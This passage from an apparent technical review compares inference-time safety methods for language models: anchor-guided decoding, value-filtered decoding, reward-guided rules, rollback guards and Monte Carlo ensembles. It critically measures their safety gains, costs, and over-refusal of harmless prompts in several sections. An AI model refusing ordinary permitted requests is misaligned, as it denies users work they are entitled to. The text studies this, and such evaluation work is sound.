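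Chawla and colleagues call the phrase-matched gain a lower bound on the true gain in safety, but in their own averages it is larger than the gain measured by the judge. The judge's figures are the better measure of harmful output. By that measure, the average share of harmful responses on AdvBench fell from 33.5% to 2.8%, which is still a large improvement.

Phrase matching can also miss nearly every refusal. When Chawla and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct as the anchor, phrase matching found refusals in 7.1% of the AdvBench responses, while the judge rated 99.6% safe. They attribute this to polite refusals that use none of the 22 phrases on their list. The list includes "I cannot" but not "I can't", which might explain much of the gap. Paramkusham had a similar problem when a search for phrases with straight apostrophes missed refusals with curly ones, which inflated one model's attack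 success rate several-fold.

Judges can also make mistakes, especially if fine-tuning changes how a model writes. *Lost in Refusal* (2026) recommends scoring harmless prompts with the same judge and having a native speaker read a sample of answers before trusting a change.

### Costs

On Llama 3.1 8B, the refusal rate on XSTest rose from 5.6% to 40.0%. Chawla and colleagues report this as over-refusal, but the full XSTest set has 200 harmful questions and 250 harmless ones, so a perfect system would refuse 44% of it. Without separate rates for harmful and harmless questions, we can't tell how much of the increase is over-refusal. The refusal rate is also unstable, as another run with the same main settings gave 24.4%.

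Refusals rose from 11.0% to 22.3% on OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless prompts that tend to trigger refusals, and from 10.0% to 26.0% on the harmless part of JailbreakBench. These rates also come from phrase matching, and the phrase list includes "illegal" and "harmful", so a helpful answer that mentions the law can count as a refusal.

Task accuracy fell by 0.4 points on both tests, from 77.0% to 76.6% on GSM8K for the maths model and from 13.1% to 12.7% on medical exam questions for the medical model. The second result means little, because guessing on a four-option test would give 25%. More importantly, these runs used a single opening, no judge and a permissive prompt for the anchor, while the main safety tests gave the anchor a safety prompt. An operator can't know in advance which requests deserve which prompt, and the drop in accuracy under the settings that produced the refusal rates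 is unknown.

With three openings, each response took about five to six and a half times as long as without AlignBeam. Finishing three responses instead of one took most of that time. A faster setting with one opening and three mixed tokens took about twice as long as without AlignBeam and, by Chawla and colleagues' estimate, kept about 80% of the safety gain.

The extra openings may not be worth the time. When Chawla and colleagues removed the judge and always returned the response with the highest-scoring opening, refusals rose from 94.4% to 97.9% on AdvBench and from 40.0% to 46.4% on XSTest. Always returning the top opening is the same as keeping only one, so it's hard to see why the faster setting should lose a fifth of the gain.

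### Where the benefit comes from

Most of the improvement comes from the first few tokens. In a test on Llama 3.1 8B with α at 0.85, choosing among three openings without any further mixed steps gave a refusal rate of 30.4% on AdvBench. Three mixed steps raised it to 92.7%, and 20 raised it only to 97.3%.

If the opening matters this much, a fixed phrase might replace the anchor. Chawla and colleagues tested this by starting the response with "I cannot comply with that request because" and letting Llama 3.1 8B continue. They also tried Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier, as a filter on either the prompt or the finished response.

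| Defence on Llama 3.1 8B | AdvBench, refused | AdvBench, judged safe | HarmBench standard, refused | HarmBench standard, judged safe | OR-Bench-Hard, refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.5 | 52.5 | 15.0 | 49.1 | 11.0 |
| Fixed opening | 97.7 | 99.0 | 82.0 | 91.6 | 23.7 |
| AlignBeam | 94.4 | 98.3 | 79.6 | 91.6 | 22.3 |
| Llama Guard on prompts | 99.4 | 100.0 | 98.2 | 98.8 | 34.5 |
| Llama Guard on responses | 99.4 | 100.0 | 98.2 | 99.4 | 34.6 |

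On harmful requests, the fixed opening did at least as well as AlignBeam. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) had found a similar effect in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. Starting the response with "I apologize, but I cannot" cut the share of harmful responses from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama 2 7B without chat training, and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma 7B. A refusal is a natural continuation of that opening, even for a model trained only to predict text.

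The fixed opening's 23.7% over-refusal rate on harmless prompts is harder to believe. If every response began with "I cannot", phrase matching would count them all as refusals. The grading probably skipped the opening, but a user would still see it, so the real rate could be close to 100%. The comparison therefore hides what should be an anchor's main advantage, its ability to leave harmless requests alone.

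Another experiment replaced the anchor with the version of Qwen2.5-3B without chat training. The refusal rate on AdvBench fell from 94.4% to 69.4%, still far above the 17.5% for Llama 3.1 8B alone. Chawla and colleagues credit the remaining gain to the search over several openings, but this is unlikely because the search achieved only 30.4% without further mixing, and removing the judge did not hurt performance. More likely, Qwen models already tend to refuse before chat training. Qwen3-8B without chat training refused 91.9% of AdvBench requests on its own.

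Safety training made the anchor better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Compared with the version without it, the safety-trained anchor raised refusals by 25 points on AdvBench and 27.5 points on standard HarmBench, while refusals on OR-Bench-Hard fell from 25.4% to 22.3%. With Qwen2.5-7B as the base model, AlignBeam refused 62.8% of OR-Bench-Hard prompts with a 0.5-billion-parameter anchor and 41.1% with a 7-billion-parameter anchor, and the smaller anchor also stopped fewer harmful responses. So almost any source of refusal openings can stop plain harmful requests, and the quality of the anchor matters most for distinguishing them from harmless ones.

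### Filters and repairs as alternatives

Chawla and colleagues argue that AlignBeam strikes a better balance than Llama Guard because it refuses fewer harmless prompts. But AlignBeam also stops fewer harmful ones, refusing 61.4% of requests on Sorry-Bench while Llama Guard refused 85.5%. If we subtract each method's refusal rate on OR-Bench-Hard from its rate on each of the four harmful test sets compared, Llama Guard scores higher on three and AlignBeam scores higher only on AdvBench.

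The speed comparison also favours AlignBeam, because Chawla and colleagues ran the prompt filter with the same three-response setup. The filter took 4.1 to 6.0 times as long as the undefended model in that setup. A normal installation should be much faster, since checking a prompt takes one pass through a classifier and doesn't require three responses.

If the original chat model is available, an operator can also repair the specialist directly. Chhabra and colleagues compare the original model's internal activations on harmful and harmless prompts to find a direction associated with refusal, then strengthen it in the specialist's weights. This adds no work at run time. For a medical version of Llama 2, it cut GCG's success rate from 31% to 6% and the success rate of harmful medical requests from 28.8% to 11.6%. It was less effective on a legal model, where GCG's success rate fell from 66%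 to 43%. Across five specialists, false refusals on 1,000 ordinary instructions changed by between −0.8 and +1.3 points, although these instructions are an easier test than OR-Bench-Hard.

AlignBeam makes more sense for a model that never had safety training, or whose original version is unavailable. Even then, an operator would want to compare it with a plain filter. Chawla and colleagues also did not test attacks designed against AlignBeam.

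## Value-filtered decoding and other classifier-guided methods

AlignBeam uses its anchor to rate three finished responses. Classifier-guided methods instead rate unfinished text, often at every token, and use the ratings to decide how the response continues. The helper only has to estimate whether the text is likely to become harmful, so it doesn't have to write anything itself.

### Guidance from Bayes' rule

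Suppose we look only at those of the base model's responses that end up safe. Bayes' rule gives the probability that token x comes next among them:

P(x | safe) = B(x) · V(x) / V₀

B(x) is the base model's probability for token x. V(x) is the value function, the chance of a safe ending, after adding x, and V₀ is that chance before adding x. Since V₀ is the same for every token, the rule multiplies each B(x) by V(x) and rescales. This is the filtering rule F(x) from the first section, with V(x) as the score.

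With exact values, which nobody has in practice, this rule would give harmful responses a probability of zero and keep the relative probabilities of safe ones. The factors V(x)/V₀ for a whole response multiply to the last value divided by the first, and the last value is 1 for a safe response and 0 for a harmful one. An operator could get the same result by generating complete responses and discarding the harmful ones, but that is slow when the base model rarely responds safely.

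In the four-token example, let the values be 0.2 for "Sure", 0.95 for "I", 0.99 for "Sorry" and 0.6 for "The". Their average, weighted by the base model's probabilities, is 0.39, so the base model alone would respond safely 39% of the time. Bayes' rule lowers the probability of "Sure" from 0.70 to 0.36. "Sure" remains possible because a fifth of the responses that start with it are safe, and the rule can still adjust the probabilities of later tokens.

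### The cost of scoring every token

An ordinary classifier takes one text and returns one score. To score every possible next token, it has to process a separate text for each token in the vocabulary, which means at least 20,000 passes for each token generated.

PPLM (Dathathri and colleagues, 2020) avoided this by changing the base model's internal activations. According to *GeDi* (Krause, Gotmare and colleagues, 2020), PPLM uses a small classifier on the model's last layer to find the change that would make the wanted attribute more likely, and adjusts the activations up to ten times per token. Each adjustment requires forward and backward passes through the model.

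GeDi uses a small language model that has learned from labelled texts, such as toxic and non-toxic comments, with the label at the start of each text. At every step the small model runs twice, once with the wanted label and once with the unwanted one. Each pass gives probabilities for the whole vocabulary, so Bayes' rule yields a classification of every candidate token. If both labels are equally common, it is:

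P(wanted | text) = P(text | wanted) / (P(text | wanted) + P(text | unwanted))

The text here includes the candidate token. The system already has the probabilities of the earlier tokens from previous steps, so it needs two passes instead of 20,000.

DExperts compares its two helper models on the next token only, while GeDi's score is based on the whole text so far and can't exceed 1. GeDi's comparison of labels also mostly cancels preferences that the labels share, such as the tendency of a model trained on film reviews to predict words like "cinematic" under both labels.

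On the largest GPT-2 model, GeDi with a 345-million-parameter helper model took 0.095 seconds per token, about 1.6 times as long as GPT-2 alone (0.060 seconds). PPLM took 3.116 seconds per token, about 52 times as long as GPT-2 alone.

Yang and Klein's FUDGE (2021) used "future discriminators", classifiers that predict from a partial text whether the finished text will have the desired attribute. The value function applies the same idea to safety.

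### Exponential and additive rules

Several later methods, including Controlled Decoding by Mudgal and colleagues (2023), replace the plain multiplication with an exponential:

G(x) = B(x) · exp(λ · V(x)) / Z

This distribution maximises the average value minus 1/λ times its KL divergence from the base model. At λ = 0 it equals the base model's distribution, and a larger λ moves more probability to tokens with high values.

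ARGS, by Khanov, Burapacheep and Li (2024), adds the two quantities instead. It scores each of the base model's K most likely tokens as B(x) + w · V(x) and picks the highest. In the four-token example, ARGS still picks "Sure" when the weight w is 0.5, picks "I" when it is 1, and picks "Sorry" only when it is above 2.5. With a large weight, the sum can favour a token that has a very low probability under the base model, and limiting the choice to K candidates helps exclude such tokens. ARGS can also replace the value with the output of an ordinary reward model, which scores how good a response is.

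Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*, object that such rules change responses that would have been safe anyway. Their own rule is a filter with a strict threshold c on the value:

F(x) = B(x) / Z if V(x) ≥ c, and 0 otherwise

This distribution has the smallest KL divergence from the base model's among all distributions that give zero probability to tokens with a value below c. The table compares the rules on the four tokens. The last row gives the probability of a safe response if the rule chooses only the first token and the base model writes the rest.

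| Opening token | Value | Base model | Bayes' rule | Exponential, λ = 2 | Exponential, λ = 10 | Filter, c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Sure" | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.002 | 0 |
| "I" | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.66 | 0.50 |
| "Sorry" | 0.99 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| "The" | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.33 |
| Safe response | – | 0.39 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.96 | 0.84 |

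On this harmful request, the exponential rule with a large λ is the safest. The filter leaves "The" with a third of the probability because its value, 0.6, is above the threshold. At c = 0.2, the filter would change nothing, since the value of "Sure" is exactly 0.2.

The filter's advantage is that it interferes less with harmless requests. If all the likely tokens have values of 0.9 or more, the filter leaves their relative probabilities unchanged. The exponential rule with λ = 10 would still multiply the odds of a token with a value of 0.99 over one with a value of 0.90 by about 2.5.

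### What the filter guarantees with exact values

Einbinder and colleagues prove that, for every prompt, the filtered model is at least as likely as the base model to respond safely. The value before a token is the average of the values after each possible token, weighted by the base model's probabilities. Removing the lowest values can't reduce this average, and applying this step backwards from the last token proves the result for the whole response. They also prove that, at every point the filtered model can reach after its first token, the probability of a safe response is at least c.

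Both results make the mild assumption that the filter always leaves at least one token to choose from. If the current value is at least c, some next token must have a value at least as high, because the current value is an average of the next tokens' values. The assumption can fail only at the first token, when a prompt is so bad that every option has a value below c.

The same assumptions imply a much stronger result than the floor of c. With exact values, the filtered model would never give a harmful response, whether c was 0.9 or 0.01. A complete response has a value of either 1 or 0, so any threshold above zero blocks the token that would complete a harmful response. A low threshold would only make the filter act later, perhaps just before the harmful part.

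### The bound on needless interventions

An intervention is needless if the base model's own response would have been safe but the filter rejects one of its tokens. For this to happen, the value has to fall below c at some point in a response that ends safely. Einbinder and colleagues prove that

P(value falls below c | safe response) ≤ c/(1 − c) · E[(1 − p)/p | safe response]

Here p is the probability that the base model responds safely to a given prompt, so (1 − p)/p is the odds of harm. E is the average over prompts that lead to safe responses.

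The proof tracks the odds of harm, (1 − V)/V, as the response to a fixed prompt grows. S is the current odds divided by the starting odds, so it begins at 1. By Bayes' rule, S also equals the probability of the text so far among harmful responses divided by its probability among safe ones.

Among responses that end safely, S is a martingale, meaning its expected next value equals its current value. We can check this on the four tokens. The odds of harm start at 0.61 to 0.39, or 1.55. Among the safe responses, 36% open with "Sure", which changes the odds to 4, and another 36% open with "I", which changes them to 0.05. "Sorry" (13%) gives odds of 0.01, and "The" (15%) gives 0.67. The weighted average of these odds is again 1.55.

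By Ville's inequality, a martingale that starts at 1 and never goes below zero has at most a 1/L probability of ever reaching a level L. For example, a gambler who starts with one coin and plays only fair games, without borrowing, has at most a 1% chance of ever holding 100 coins.

If c = 0.2 and the base model responds harmfully to a prompt 5% of the time, the odds of harm start at 1 to 19. A value of 0.2 corresponds to odds of 4 to 1, which are 76 times as high. The probability that a safe response ever reaches that value is therefore at most 1/76, or about 1.3%.

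The figure is the same if 5% is the average over many different prompts. Prompts with a high p contribute more of the safe responses, and this weighting cancels the p in the denominator. The average odds in the formula therefore equal the overall share of harmful responses divided by the overall share of safe ones, 0.05/0.95, however unevenly the harm is spread across prompts. Multiplying by 0.2/0.8 gives 1.3%. Thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9 give 5.3% and 47%, respectively.

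The bound gets weaker as harmful responses become more common. If the base model responded harmfully half the time, the bound would allow needless interventions in up to 25% of safe responses at a threshold of 0.2, and in up to 100% at a threshold of 0.5, where it would be uninformative.

### What survives when the values are estimates

A real system has to estimate the values, so Einbinder and colleagues trained a small three-layer network that takes the base model's internal activations as input. For the training data, the base model answered 5,000 prompts 16 or 24 times each, and a Llama 3.1 8B judge labelled each response as safe or unsafe.

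The paper acknowledges that the bound on needless interventions may fail when values are estimated. The proofs of the two safety results also no longer apply in that case. A classifier that rates a harmful continuation above a safe one can make the filtered model less safe than the base model, and no threshold rules this out.

The published examples include this kind of error. When asked about making Molotov cocktails, the base model declined and suggested reading about their history, while the filtered model began to describe a Molotov cocktail.

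Calibration restores only the bound on needless interventions. The operator collects safe responses from the base model, records the lowest estimated value in each, and chooses the highest threshold that leaves few enough of these minimums below it. With 860 safe responses and a limit of 5%, for example, at most 42 minimums may fall below the threshold. This technique, conformal risk control, guarantees that the filter will intervene on a new safe response with a probability of at most 5%, averaged over possible calibration sets. The guarantee requires new prompts to resemble the calibration prompts, but it holds even if the classifier is useless and the filter makes nothing safer.

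Einbinder and colleagues also argue that the filter tolerates estimation errors better than the exponential rule, since an error matters only if it moves a value across the threshold. In the four-token example with c = 0.5, errors of less than 0.1 can't change the filter's output, but under the exponential rule with λ = 10 they could shift about 45% of the probability between tokens. Larger errors can make the filter fail badly. If the classifier overrates "Sure" by 0.3 and underrates "The" by slightly more than 0.1, the filter readmits "Sure" and gives it 78% of the probability.

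In an experiment with random noise, the filter gave safer responses than Controlled Decoding in 14 of 15 comparisons. But Controlled Decoding ran at λ = 0.2, the weakest setting in the study, and was already less safe on all three datasets without noise. Einbinder and colleagues chose the settings to target similar average values for both methods. On one dataset, the heaviest noise lowered the filter's share of safe responses from 93.5% to 87.5%, while Controlled Decoding's share was 79.5% both without noise and with the heaviest noise. These results support the claim that the filter remains safer under noise, but not that noise affects it less.

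### How much safety the filter added

The system first draws one token from the base model and checks its value. If the token fails, the system draws 39 more and takes the first that passes. If all 40 fail, it takes the one with the highest value, even though this breaks the rule. Checking an accepted token should add little computation, because the base model has to process that token anyway to choose the next one.

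Einbinder and colleagues tested the filter on ordinary prompts from three public safety datasets, not on jailbreaks. The table gives results for Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, where 84% of the base model's responses were safe. The first column is the limit the operator sets on needless interventions.

| Limit | Safe responses | Helpful responses | Responses left unchanged | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
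| 5% | 83.0% | 50.0% | 83.2% | 68.9 |
| 25% | 89.5% | 47.5% | 63.6% | 65.4 |
| 45% | 93.5% | 45.0% | 44.2% | 61.7 |
| 65% | 96.0% | 43.0% | 31.4% | 57.4 |
| 85% | 96.0% | 42.0% | 12.8% | 44.7 |

With needless interventions limited to 5%, the filter did not measurably improve safety. Reaching 93.5% safety required a limit of 45%, and the measured rate of needless interventions stayed close to the limit throughout. In theory, with exact values and a harm rate of 16%, a 5% limit would allow a threshold of about 0.21, and every response would be safe. The filter fell short of this mainly because of errors in the estimated values, although the classifier was quite good at separating safe responses from unsafe ones.

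The loss of helpfulness is partly intentional. The judge counted a response as helpful if it did what the user asked, including when the user asked for help with a crime, so every new refusal lowers the score.

The model that judged safety had also labelled the classifier's training data, using the same instructions, so the filter may have learned some of the judge's mistakes. The researchers agreed with the judge on 256 of 280 responses (91%) in a balanced sample.

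The filter kept responses much closer to the base model's than did ARGS, Controlled Decoding and CARDS, another exponential method, all of which changed every response. Its advantage in helpfulness at a given level of safety was smaller, and it had none on PKU-SafeRLHF, one of the three datasets. The filter therefore best suits an operator who wants to preserve the base model's behaviour, and isn't clearly better for someone who mainly wants safe and useful responses.

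### "Almost surely safe" responses

Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, aim for a stronger guarantee, that responses are safe "almost surely", meaning with probability 1. Their system, InferenceGuard, gives each response a safety budget. A learned cost model scores harmful content as the text is generated, and the system subtracts these scores from the budget. A response that exhausts its budget receives an infinite penalty.

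They prove that if an optimal policy (a rule for choosing tokens) exists under this penalty and its expected cost is finite, its responses stay within the budget almost surely. Otherwise, responses that broke the budget would have positive probability, and the infinite penalty would make the expected cost infinite.

The theorem is correct, but it assumes that a policy with finite cost exists for the given model and prompt, and it doesn't show that InferenceGuard finds one. In practice, InferenceGuard replaces the infinite penalty with a large number and searches for good responses by sampling 128 continuations of 32 tokens each, keeping the best quarter and repeating. A critic with about 0.7 billion parameters can help by predicting whether an unfinished response will stay within the budget.

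"Safe" here also means only that the cost model's total stays at or below 10, so the guarantee doesn't cover harmful responses that the cost model misses. The theory assumes that costs are never negative, but many of the average costs Ji and colleagues report are below zero, and they don't explain how the system handles this.

On prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, InferenceGuard with the critic raised the share of responses within the budget from 29.5% to 91.0% for Alpaca-7B, a model without safety training, and from 75.9% to 100% for Beaver-7B, which had safety training. With Alpaca-7B, 9% of responses still exceeded the budget, although under the theorem they should almost surely stay within it. The cost model that guided the search also scored the results, so a separate judge might find more harm.

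The search increased the average time per response from 1.1 to 71 seconds for Alpaca and from 1.2 to 39 seconds for Beaver.

Ji and colleagues also show that a cost model's score can be misleading on its own. When they ran a version of ARGS guided by the cost model on Beaver, 98.4% of its responses stayed within the budget. But its average reward, a measure of helpfulness, fell from 5.83 to 0.01, and the sample responses are barely grammatical. The cost model doesn't penalise broken text if it contains no recognisable harm.

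### Limiting the average cost

Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, settle for a weaker guarantee that is easier to achieve. Their method, LARA, combines a learned reward r for helpfulness with a learned cost c for harm, so c is no longer a threshold here:

score = r − λ · c

Many systems use a score like this with a hand-picked λ. LARA instead computes λ from a limit on the average cost. It samples several responses to each of a small set of prompts and uses them to estimate the average cost for a given λ. Since a larger λ never raises the average cost, LARA can use binary search to find the value that meets the limit.

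The guarantee applies to the distribution that weights each complete response by its probability under the base model times exp(score/β), where β controls how far the result may move from the base model. Chittepu and colleagues prove that, at the optimal λ, this distribution has the highest reward, after a KL penalty, among distributions that meet the limit on average cost. Because the limit applies only to the average, many harmless responses can offset a few very harmful ones.

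They also bound the error from estimating λ on a sample, but the bound looks too loose to be useful. If the reward and the cost are at most 1 in absolute value, β is 1, and the search covers λ up to 2, one term of the bound is about 82,000 divided by the square root of the number of responses per prompt. Reducing this term to 0.1 would take more than 600 billion responses to each prompt. The actual error is probably far smaller.

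The simplest way to use the score is best-of-N sampling, which generates N complete responses and returns the highest-scoring one. This only approximates the theorem's distribution, but in tests on two 3-billion-parameter models, the average cost met the limit at the calculated λ and exceeded it at smaller values.

LARA can also supply the score for token-by-token methods such as ARGS and Controlled Decoding. Chittepu and colleagues call this version a "heuristic" because the exact probability of the next token would depend on every possible way of finishing the response. In their tests with learned reward and cost models, all the token-level methods were less harmful than the model they started from, but also less helpful. They suggest ARGS did poorly because its reward model was trained on complete responses but was used to score partial ones. The version of Controlled Decoding they tested,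 which predicts the eventual reward from a partial response, did better.

Among the methods that leave the weights unchanged, best-of-N with the calculated λ had the best balance, but a model retrained for safety did better. GPT-4o-mini, used as a second judge, gave best-of-N almost the same ratings at λ = 0, at the calculated value and above it. Chittepu and colleagues note that its ratings for helpfulness and harmlessness were strongly correlated (0.73, compared with 0.13 for the learned models), so it may not have separated the two. It is also possible that λ changed the learned scores more than it changed the harm in the text.

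### Watching the stream and rolling back

A system can also intervene only when it detects harmful text. *CARE* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) does this with a guard model, a classifier that reads the response as it grows. The system holds the latest 40 tokens in a buffer before showing them to the user, and the guard checks the text every 20 tokens. If the guard finds harm, the system deletes the buffer, returns the base model to its earlier state and generates the 40 tokens again with some form of correction. It tries this up to five times.

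Hu and colleagues tested three corrections on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with prompts from BeaverTails, a public safety dataset. Contrastive decoding subtracts the logits of an uncensored copy of the model, and ARGS adds a safety score. The third correction, introspection, has the model criticise its own partial response, starting with "...oh I'm sorry, I just realized". The criticism becomes part of the response, and the model continues from there. In the table, quality is the percentage of comparisons in which GPT-4o preferred the system's response to its own. The wait is the average number of tokens a user has to wait for, including the first 40.

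| Method | Harmful responses | Quality | Wait in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive decoding on every token | 6.55% | 0.01 | – |
| ARGS on every token | 11.59% | 53.12 | – |
| Rollback, no correction | 10.06% | 58.34 | 66.15 |
| Rollback, contrastive decoding | 4.57% | 49.63 | 57.71 |
| Rollback, ARGS | 6.59% | 56.20 | 61.06 |
| Rollback, introspection | 4.53% | 55.95 | 57.06 |

Without any defence, 12.28% of the responses were harmful. For both contrastive decoding and ARGS, correcting only after an alarm was safer and less damaging than correcting every token.

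However, the collapse of always-on contrastive decoding is weak evidence about other rules that act on every token. Hu and colleagues subtract the uncensored model's logits at full strength, and their formula includes no cut-off on rare tokens. It therefore scores tokens only by the ratio of probabilities, the same score that ranked "NetMessage" first for Li and colleagues, so DExperts would probably have been a stronger baseline.

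Introspection was about as safe as contrastive decoding after a rollback and gave better responses. Much of its effect comes from the opening phrase. Inserting only "...oh I'm sorry, I just realized" and letting the model continue cut harmful responses to 6.09% and achieved about 70% of full introspection's improvement over a plain rollback. Chawla and colleagues' fixed refusal had a similar effect at the start of a response.

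A larger buffer helped more than extra attempts. With more attempts, the share of harmful responses levelled off at around 4.5%, but with a larger buffer it fell to about 1% at an average wait of 120 tokens. This is probably because a system with a short buffer can't retract text that has already reached the user, and that text may commit the model to a harmful response. However, quality declined gradually as the wait grew.

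Hu and colleagues also tried a lower-overhead version that rolls back once and then applies contrastive decoding to the rest of the response without further checks. At full strength, it cut harmful responses to 3.54% and the wait to 40 tokens, but quality fell to 45.41. The wait figures exclude the guard model's running time, which Hu and colleagues acknowledge is an obstacle to deployment.

Some of the CARE team worked on the Qwen models at Alibaba, but the paper presents CARE as a research framework and reports only benchmark tests. Einbinder and colleagues also released a version of their filter for vLLM, a widely used program for serving models. Neither paper shows that a developer combines token distributions in a deployed product. Separate guards are easier to find ready-made, and Hu and colleagues give Llama Guard and OpenAI's moderation service as examples. An operator can add one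 of these without changing the base model's probabilities.

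## Sequential Monte Carlo ensembles: combining whole texts instead of single tokens

The composition rules so far combine and rescale the models' distributions one token at a time. The same formulas also apply to whole texts, because a model's probability for a text is the product of its probabilities for each token in turn. Chan and colleagues show that the two procedures can give widely different results, and they describe an algorithm that approximates the whole-text version.

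### Adding a second token

Take the four openings again, and suppose the base model continues "I" with "can" 95% of the time and with "cannot" 5% of the time, while the safety-tuned model does the reverse. After each of the other openings, both models are certain of the same next token. An equal-weight product then gives these probabilities:

| Text | Base model | Safety-tuned model | Product, token by token | Product of whole texts |
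|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Sure …" | 0.700 | 0.050 | 0.287 | 0.357 |
| "I can …" | 0.143 | 0.018 | 0.176 | 0.095 |
| "I cannot …" | 0.008 | 0.333 | 0.176 | 0.095 |
| "Sorry …" | 0.050 | 0.550 | 0.254 | 0.317 |
| "The …" | 0.100 | 0.050 | 0.108 | 0.135 |

Under the token-level rule, "I" is the most likely opening, with probability 0.35. The models then assign very different probabilities to the next token. Their product gives "can" and "cannot" √(0.95 · 0.05), or 0.22, each, for a total of 0.44. The token-level rule scales this total back up to 1. The whole-text product keeps it at 0.44, which lowers the weight of every text that opens with "I", so the opening's probability falls to 0.19.

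In general, if Z₁, Z₂ and so on are the totals before rescaling at each position, then

whole-text product ∝ token-level product · Z₁ · Z₂ · … · Zₙ

A small total means that the models disagree at that point. The token-level rule throws this information away at every step.

### Why a token rule can't look ahead

A token rule picks "I" without any information about the disagreement that follows. *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs* (Lew, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with one model and a fixed constraint. The model had to continue "The Fed says" without using any word longer than five letters. Blocking each token that broke the rule produced "the cost of a 30-yr fixed mortg", because "mortg" is within the limit but can't be completed without exceeding it.

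According to *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo* (Loula, LeBrun and colleagues, 2025), a token rule would be exact if its score for a partial text included the average result over all possible endings. The value function in the previous section is such an average, so Bayes' rule with exact values meets this condition. For a product of two models, the score would have to include how much the models will agree over every possible continuation.

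Nobody can compute this efficiently in general. *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (Pachet and Roy, 2026) proves that even finding the exact probability that a model's text ends at a given length is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula. The result also applies to products of two models' distributions, because the second model could be one that writes only texts of that length, all with equal probability.

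*Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling* (Arnon, Bogdanov and colleagues, October 2026) shows that good approximations are also impossible in some cases for efficient samplers that choose each token from the text so far. The result assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. If f is such a function, no efficient sampler of this kind can come close to writing f(x) followed by x for a random x.

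Two very simple models are enough to create Arnon and colleagues' hard case, although they don't discuss combining models. Both models write two random strings and then a verdict. The first always writes "ok", while the second writes "ok" if applying f to the second string gives the first, and "bad" otherwise. Each model is easy to run, but their whole-text product contains only the pairs that are hard to sample. Therefore, no efficient token rule can reproduce every whole-text product. Ordinary language is far less contrived, so approximations may still work well in practice.

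### Physicists who are also authors

Chan and colleagues measured the difference on GPT-2 with two prompts, "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is". They wanted completions that are likely under both, such as the names of physicists who also write books. They generated 200 completions and scored each with both the token-level product and the whole-text product. The reference score was each completion's probability after "My favorite physicist and author is".

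The whole-text scores had a correlation of 0.958 with the reference, compared with 0.090 for the token-level scores, which is indistinguishable from zero in a sample of this size. The token-level product gave too much probability to "a great guy." and too little to "Carl Sagan." Both prompts make "a" a likely next word, so the token-level rule favours it, even though "a" mostly leads to completions that are unlikely under the whole-text product.

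The real gap is probably smaller than the difference between these two numbers. The 200 completions came from a search for high token-level scores, so those scores vary less than they would in a broader sample, which by itself lowers their correlation with anything else. The experiment also covers only one pair of prompts on a small, old model. But the effect is in the direction the mathematics predicts.

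### From the minimum to the maximum

The product is one member of a family, the generalised means, which a single number τ controls. With weight w on the base model, the combined probability of a text x is

M(x) = (w · B(x)^τ + (1 − w) · S(x)^τ)^(1/τ) / Z

The product is the limit as τ approaches 0, and the minimum and maximum are the limits at the two extremes. For example, suppose a text has a probability of 0.1 under the base model and one in a million under the safety-tuned model. With equal weights, the rules give these scores before rescaling:

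| Rule | τ | Score | One model can veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | −∞ | 0.000001 | Yes |
| Harmonic mean | −1 | 0.000002 | Yes |
| Product | 0 | 0.0003 | Yes |
| Average (mixture) | 1 | 0.05 | No |
| Quadratic mean | 2 | 0.07 | No |
| Maximum | +∞ | 0.1 | No |

When τ is zero or less, a text is impossible if any model gives it zero probability. Softmax never produces an exact zero, so with real models τ determines how much a very low probability counts. In this example, the minimum is over 300 times as strict as the product.

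Rescaling weakens even the minimum. The whole-text minimum can exceed the safety-tuned model's own probability, because the rule divides by the overlap between the models, and this overlap shrinks as texts get longer. In the running example it is 0.30 after one token and 0.175 after two. (Consensus sampling, covered in a later section, uses a median and can return no answer when the overlap is small.)

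The whole-text average can be sampled exactly by picking one of the models at random and letting it write the entire response. Chan and colleagues point out that its accuracy is therefore the average of the models' accuracies. The same is true of its rate of harmful responses. If the base model gives harmful responses 80% of the time and the safety-tuned model 10%, an equal whole-text average gives them 45% of the time, and no choice of weights makes it safer than the safety-tuned model alone.

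### Many drafts at once

For the other rules, Chan and colleagues use sequential Monte Carlo, a statistical method that develops many partial texts in parallel. Statisticians call these texts particles. For the product, the algorithm works as follows:

1. Start with M empty texts, each with a weight of 1. M is 10 in the main tests.
2. Extend each text by one token, drawn from the token-level product.
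3. Multiply the text's weight by the total Z that the product had before rescaling.
4. If the weights have become too uneven, draw M texts from the current set in proportion to their weights, with repeats allowed, and make the weights equal again.
5. Repeat until every text has ended, then draw the response from the final set in proportion to the weights.

(For the minimum, step 2 compares the models' probabilities for the whole text so far instead of for the next token.)

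Suppose four of ten texts open with "I". After the second token, these four each have a weight of 0.44 and the other six each have a weight of 1, so the weighted share of "I" falls from 40% to 23%. To decide whether to redraw, the algorithm computes the effective sample size, which is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. Here it is about 8.9, just below the threshold of 9 used in the main tests, so the algorithm redraws. With a very large number of texts, the share of "I" would settle at 19%, the whole-text value.

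A single text has no other weights to be compared with, so the result is the ordinary token-level product. As the number of texts M grows, the output approaches the whole-text distribution, but some error remains for any fixed M.

### Working on bytes

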